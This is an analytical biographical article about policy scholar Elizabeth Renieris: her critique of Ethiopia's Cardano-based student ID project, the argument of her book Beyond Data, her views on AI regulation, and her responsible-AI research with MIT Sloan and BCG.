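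Senators Kyrsten Sinema and Cynthia Lummis introduced a version in 2023. *Promote Digital IDs* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, was still urging Congress to pass it. By September 2025 Foster was calling for a federal body to audit identity technologies (Route Fifty's *US needs an agency to call ‘balls and strikes’ on digital IDs* (2025)). In early 2026 he and Representative Pete Sessions, a Republican, introduced a different bill, which would give states grants to modernise their identity systems and create secure digital IDs (MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Propose Federal Grants to Boost Secure Digital IDs* (2026)).

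### CIGI and the Ethiopian identity project

CIGI, founded in 2001 in Waterloo, Ontario, studies international governance. Renieris's first essay for it, in February 2021, was about Facebook's decision to block news in Australia. She became a senior fellow in December 2022, according to a profile on The Org, a website that collects professional biographies.

It is unclear whether the fellowship continues. An undated biography from her consultancy, HACKYLAWYER, lists it as current, but her 2026 SXSW London biography omits it. The SXSW biography also omits her Berkman Klein affiliation, so she may simply have shortened the list.

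Several of the essays returned to digital identity. In April 2021 she argued that vaccine passports were part of a wider "rollout of digital identity infrastructure" that the pandemic had sped up, rather than a passing health measure, as the Berkman Klein Center quotes her. She had worried about temporary measures since her time at Homeland Security. In January 2022 she wrote about Web3, a proposed version of the internet built on blockchains. Its promoters told sceptics to build something better, and she replied that there is "a time to build and a time to repair" (Centre for International Governance Innovation's *Amid the Hype over Web3, Informed Skepticism Is Critical* (2022)).

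Her fullest case study was Ethiopia. In April 2021 the government had confirmed a deal for digital identities that would use the Cardano blockchain and store the educational records of five million students. The World Economic Forum's *Ethiopia’s blockchain deal is a watershed moment* (2021) welcomed it as a sign that blockchain was starting to serve social welfare as well as investors. Charles Hoskinson, Cardano's founder, said that each student's data would "follow them into the economic world", and he hoped eventually to build a national system.

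By December Ethiopia was in a civil war. In *Why a Little-Known Blockchain-Based Identity Project in Ethiopia Should Concern Us All*, Renieris (2021) complained that almost nobody was scrutinising the project. She mainly argued that running a system on many computers does not spread power. People who held Cardano's currency could vote on how the network developed, while Ethiopians had no say. If the network failed, every identity system that relied on it would fail too. She also objected that such networks earn more as transactions increase, which creates an incentive to multiply identity checks. She wrote that national identity schemes were already risky, but that building them on blockchain "could be catastrophic".

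The project never became large enough to test that prediction, because the national expansion did not happen. Input Output's *Delivering change in Ethiopia*, the developer's own account, says that the contract began with a pilot for 10,000 students and that the five million were part of a possible second phase. War and changes in government delayed the pilot by a year. By June 2023 it had registered 38,000 pupils, well above its target but less than 1 percent of the five million.

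Input Output presents the pilot as proof that the technology worked, and it may well have worked. But Renieris objected mostly to who would control the system and who would profit from it, and a small pilot could not settle those questions. The company says it took no payment and funded the work itself. However, Hoskinson has since described a plan to use identity and digital wallets to bring people in poorer markets "into the cryptocurrency space", so Renieris's suspicion of a commercial motive was reasonable.

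## Oxford, Beyond Data and views on AI regulation, 2021 to 2026

In October 2021, while still directing the Notre Dame–IBM lab, Renieris became a senior research associate at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Her book *Beyond Data* came out in February 2023, and in an interview later that year she explained how she would regulate AI. Her most recent research, with MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, is about how companies manage the technology.

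### The Oxford post

The Lab announced the appointment on October 28, 2021. The Institute, part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, was then eight months old. Renieris planned to study the ethical problems of digital identity systems that use AI, and how to govern those systems better. According to the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Lab, she said that the pandemic had sped up the spread of these systems and that "their ethical challenges are quickly outpacing technological ones". The topic followed directly from her testimony to Congress that July, much of which was about AI face checks.

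The research associate title is an affiliation and probably not a full-time job. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Introducing our Research Associates nominated in 2021* names 14 people, several of whom worked mainly elsewhere, including a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey and a professor in Australia. When Renieris spoke in May 2023 on a panel about AI accountability hosted by a professor from the Institute, OxTalks, the university's events listing, gave her affiliation as Harvard.

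She still appears to hold the post. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Research Associates* page listed her in January 2026. She is not on the institute's *Institute team* page of August 2026, but that page lists core staff, not associates. Her 2026 biography for SXSW London uses the Oxford title and also describes her as the first expert-in-residence at the London AI Hub, but gives no start date or description of that role.

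### The argument of *Beyond Data*

In *Beyond Data*, Renieris argues that for fifty years lawmakers have made the mistake of trying to protect people by regulating information about them. "My book isn't about data, not really," she told the IET, a British engineering institution.

She begins with the first data protection laws, which European countries passed in the 1970s as governments built databases of their citizens. A known organisation held a known set of records for a stated purpose, so it made sense to tell people what was on file and let them object. In Renieris's view, later laws, including the GDPR, kept this model even though the way data were collected and shared had changed. Phones, sensors and AI systems now gather data constantly and pass them through so many companies that few firms can trace their own data. She calls the idea that an individual could control all this "pure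 fantasy".

Renieris then extends the point she made to Congress, that a system can keep its data secret and still harm people. If privacy means only confidentiality and security, she argues, a company can do almost anything as long as it guards the data. It can also avoid personal data altogether, for example by using synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, for purposes the law would forbid with the originals. She adds that the largest firms bring more and more activity into their own systems in the name of privacy, and then use privacy as "a shield against competition".

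Emotion recognition, which she discusses in the book, illustrates the point. Suppose a warehouse installs cameras that estimate whether its workers are bored or angry. The software analyses the video inside the camera, deletes it at once and sends the manager an encrypted score. Workers with low scores get fewer shifts. The company has collected little data, kept it briefly and secured it well, but its workers now have to control their facial expressions all day.

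Renieris therefore wants to start from the person. International law recognises more than thirty human rights and freedoms, and she argues that technology policy has focused on only two, privacy and free expression. The warehouse also raises questions about freedom of thought, fair working conditions, and discrimination if the software misreads some groups more often than others. She calls human rights "the only truly human-centric, technology-neutral approach". People have these rights whatever technology a company uses, so lawmakers would not need a new set for each invention.

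### Reviews and objections

The IET's reviewer liked the book, writing that it did not go in circles as debates about data privacy often do. The legal scholar Anna Su, in *New Technologies and the Return to Human Rights* (2023), praised its history of privacy law and its account of where current rules fall short. But she found it "light on details" about what a human rights approach would involve in practice. She argued that few people dispute that human rights treaties apply to AI, so the useful work is showing what they require in a particular case, such as an automated welfare system.

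Dao (2024) went further in *A Historiography of Amnesia*, arguing that Renieris, like many who write about technology, treats human rights as universally accepted and forgets a large body of scholarship that criticises them. He called her return to the origins of human rights "a nostalgic fantasy of an ahistorical, apolitical human rights past". Su had also noted that academic criticism of human rights peaked in the decade before the pandemic.

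Renieris had partly anticipated this criticism. She told Information Age in 2023 that governments were far less willing to cooperate than when they drew up the main human rights agreements after the world wars. But she was talking about whether states will act on human rights today, while Dao doubts that these rights were ever above politics. His criticism matters most where rights conflict. If a newspaper wants to publish a photograph that its subject wants to keep private, somebody has to choose between free expression and privacy, even though a list of rights will include both.

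European law presents a more specific problem for the book, because it already treats data protection as a fundamental right. Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data, separate from the Article 7 right to private life. Under Article 1, the GDPR's purpose is to protect people's fundamental rights and freedoms. Organisations must assess the danger before they start a project that is likely to put those rights at high risk. The claim that lawmakers protected data and forgot people is therefore an unfair description of the GDPR's text.

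Renieris's argument is fairer as a description of practice. She calls data protection a "derivative" right that has drifted away from the human rights it came from, and the history supports her. In 1975 the scholar Frits Hondius, whom Su quotes, defined data protection as rules that protect first individuals' rights, freedoms and interests, and then stored information from loss or tampering. Companies have found the second half easier to turn into a checklist. But this history also suggests enforcing data protection law as the human rights law it was meant to be, a more modest remedy than moving "beyond data". A regulator could decide that the warehouse's scores are unfair under the GDPR, however well the company encrypts them. In the 2023 interview Renieris herself recommended using data protection laws in keeping with their "original aims".

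The other difficulty is that human rights treaties bind states, not companies. Su observes that lawyers have always understood rights as limits on state power, whereas *Beyond Data* is largely about companies. A warehouse worker generally cannot sue an employer for breaching a UN treaty. The state has a duty to protect workers from such abuses, but it has to do so by passing and enforcing ordinary laws. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011, companies should respect human rights, but the principles are not binding.

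This explains why Renieris's approach worked so well on immunity passports and is harder to apply to advertising or office software. With the passports, governments would have been restricting people's movement, so she could ask whether the restriction was lawful, necessary and proportionate. Legislators can use human rights to decide what to protect from companies, but they still have to write the statute. *Beyond Data* is more convincing as a guide for them than as a replacement for the laws it criticises.

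### Existing laws first

Renieris turned from data to AI regulation in the 2023 interview with Information Age. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had suggested that AI might need a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Renieris suspected a delaying tactic, because a global regulator would be hard to agree on and companies could meanwhile claim that no rules applied to them. She said that countries had already been cooperating on AI for about a decade through groups such as the OECD, and that technology companies had been asking for a fresh start since the 1990s.

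She estimated that existing laws could cover "potentially 90 per cent or more" of the ways people use AI. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, for example, it still has to obey financial and consumer protection law. She thought regulators mainly lacked money and training. A new agency would compete with them for both, and would lack their experience of applying the law to earlier technologies.

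Asked what she would do first as "Emperor of the World", Renieris said she would enforce competition law. She said large companies let risky technology develop in small firms that few regulators watch, and then absorb it. Her example was OpenAI, which she described as "absorbed by Microsoft". This was an overstatement, because Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI but OpenAI remained a separate company. Competition law is harder to apply to that kind of arrangement than to a takeover.

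Her priorities also reflected her concern about malicious use of AI, which she rated ten out of ten. She was thinking of harms that were already happening, such as fake pornography, scams using cloned voices, and discrimination. She doubted that AI would replace white-collar workers and expected it to change their jobs instead.

Her wish to rely on existing law is largely consistent with the book she had just published. The book is about the failure of laws centred on data, while most of the laws she recommended in the interview regulate what companies do to customers and competitors. Her figure of 90 percent is harder to defend. She gave no method for it, and a law can apply to a use of AI without dealing with it well, which is the same complaint she makes about data protection.

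### The case for new rules

The best argument for new rules starts from the models underlying AI products, whereas Renieris was counting uses of AI. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and thousands of companies may build products on the same one. If it is biased, a bank's loan software and an employer's recruitment software may both inherit the bias. Existing law can be applied to the bank and the employer, but neither of them built the model, and they may be unable to fix it. The *GPAI Policy Brief*, published in April 2023 to influence the EU's AI Act, argued that regulators could not deal with such risks through the final products alone and also had to hold the original developers responsible for their data and design choices.

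Two years later this was still a problem. Philip Dawson of Armilla AI, one of the experts in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Hold General-Purpose AI Producers Accountable* (2025), said that responsibility falls on the company that uses the model "even if the root cause lies within the foundation model". *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the EU dropped a proposed AI liability directive in early 2025. People harmed by AI in Europe therefore still depend mostly on more general liability laws.

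Even rules written for AI can be out of date. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue that policymakers designed many of their tools for systems that do one task, and that some of the assumptions behind those tools fail for general-purpose models. For example, an auditor can check whether software that sorts job applications treats men and women alike, but a general-purpose model has no single task to check. The older laws Renieris had in mind may still be useful, but a regulator with more money and the same powers could still miss faults that begin with the developer.

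The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) examines how the law divides duties among those who build a foundation model, those who adapt it, those who put it into a product and those who use it. Developers of general-purpose models must give technical information to the European AI Office and the companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. The Act relaxes some of these duties for open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk.

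The Act also bans most emotion recognition at work, so the warehouse's cameras would be illegal in the EU even if they handled data perfectly. This is close to what Renieris calls for in *Beyond Data*, a rule that limits what a company may do to people and not just how it handles their data. But the ban came from a new law about AI, so it supports her book better than it supports her advice to start with existing laws.

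By 2026 some heads of AI companies were asking for new laws too. In November Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training. This does not fit the tactic Renieris described in 2023, because a national law that can stop a company is more practical than a global agency and a greater threat to the company asking for it. Her suspicion was still worth having, because in October The Next Web had reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, on a draft that the company was circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was not precise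 enough and that it would rewrite it.

The 2026 proposals also show that a count of uses doesn't measure how harmful each use is. Fraud law covers thousands of scams that use cloned voices, but it does little to help a government stop a company from training a dangerous model. Renieris's remaining 10 percent of uses could include the most harmful ones.

Human rights remain part of the international discussion of AI, and the UN Human Rights Council passed a resolution on AI in October 2026. The Council's resolutions are not legally binding, so a human rights approach still depends on national governments to act.

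### Research on responsible AI

Since 2022 Renieris has also worked on a research programme run by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Its subject is "responsible AI", the business term for the policies a company uses to keep its AI from causing harm. She was first author of its September 2022 report, *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (Renieris, Kiron and Mills, 2022), which drew on a survey of more than 1,000 managers. Fewer than a quarter of organisations had a complete responsible AI programme, according to BCG (2022), and Renieris spoke of "a gap between aspirations and reality".

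She was guest editor of the 2023 study, which looked at AI tools that companies get from outside suppliers. The researchers surveyed 1,240 people at organisations with annual revenues of at least $100 million, in 59 industries and 87 countries. According to BizTechReports, 53 percent of organisations used only outside tools, and such tools accounted for 55 percent of all AI failures.

The survey shows how many companies depend on AI that somebody else made, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. The second figure does not show that outside tools are less reliable than those companies build for themselves. If all the organisations had failures equally often, the 53 percent that use only outside tools would by themselves account for 53 percent of failures, all from those tools.

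The programme also asks a panel of experts each year to respond to a series of statements. In 2024, one statement concerned whether international standards were sufficiently aligned. Renieris and her co-authors responded in *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies Serious About Responsible AI*, which repeats her view that companies should not wait for the world to agree on rules.

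In 2025, 73 percent of the panel agreed that the producers of general-purpose AI can be held accountable for how they develop it. The resulting article called binding regulation a necessary baseline and recommended independent watchdogs with technical expertise and enough funding. The article favoured new institutions more than Renieris did in 2023, when she worried that they would draw resources from existing regulators. But it reports the programme's joint conclusions, so it is weaker evidence of her own opinion than the interview.

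Another article that year, MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability*, returned to her 2018 question of how a company could explain a neural network's results. The panel debated whether human oversight could make such explanations unnecessary. The subtitle, *How to Avoid Rubber-Stamping Recommendations*, points to the problem with that idea, since an employee who cannot see why a system recommended refusing a loan has little basis for overruling it.

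In 2026 Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe published *Beyond the Model*, about what AI does to the people who work with it. They named five effects, as People Managing People's *There’s a Name for What’s Happening to Your Employees’ Judgment* reports:

- relying on AI too much;
- losing skills;
- losing control over one's work;
- having to work more intensively;
- "AI brain fry", or mental exhaustion from using or supervising too many AI tools.

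These problems mostly affect people who still have their jobs, which fits her 2023 expectation that AI would change office work more than replace it. But the authors also want companies to tell workers openly which tasks AI will eliminate and what help they will get.

The evidence for the five effects comes partly from other research. In a study by BCG and the University of California, Riverside, 14 percent of workers who used AI said they had experienced brain fry, and they made 39 percent more major mistakes than those who had not. This is a correlation, and overwork unrelated to AI might explain both the exhaustion and the mistakes. Data Privacy Brasil's *Responsible AI and Workforce Impact* reports that nearly 80 percent of the expert panel agreed that responsible AI should cover effects on the workforce, but this measures what the experts think companies should do, not how common the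 harms are. BCG advises clients on responsible AI programmes, so it has a commercial interest in companies wanting broader ones.

The main recommendation is sensible even if the harms turn out to be smaller. Renieris and her co-authors want companies to consider an AI tool's effects on workers before buying it, alongside its cost, performance and legal compliance, and to be prepared to reject it because of those effects. This may be difficult in practice because, according to People Managing People, the executives responsible for staff rarely help choose the technology.
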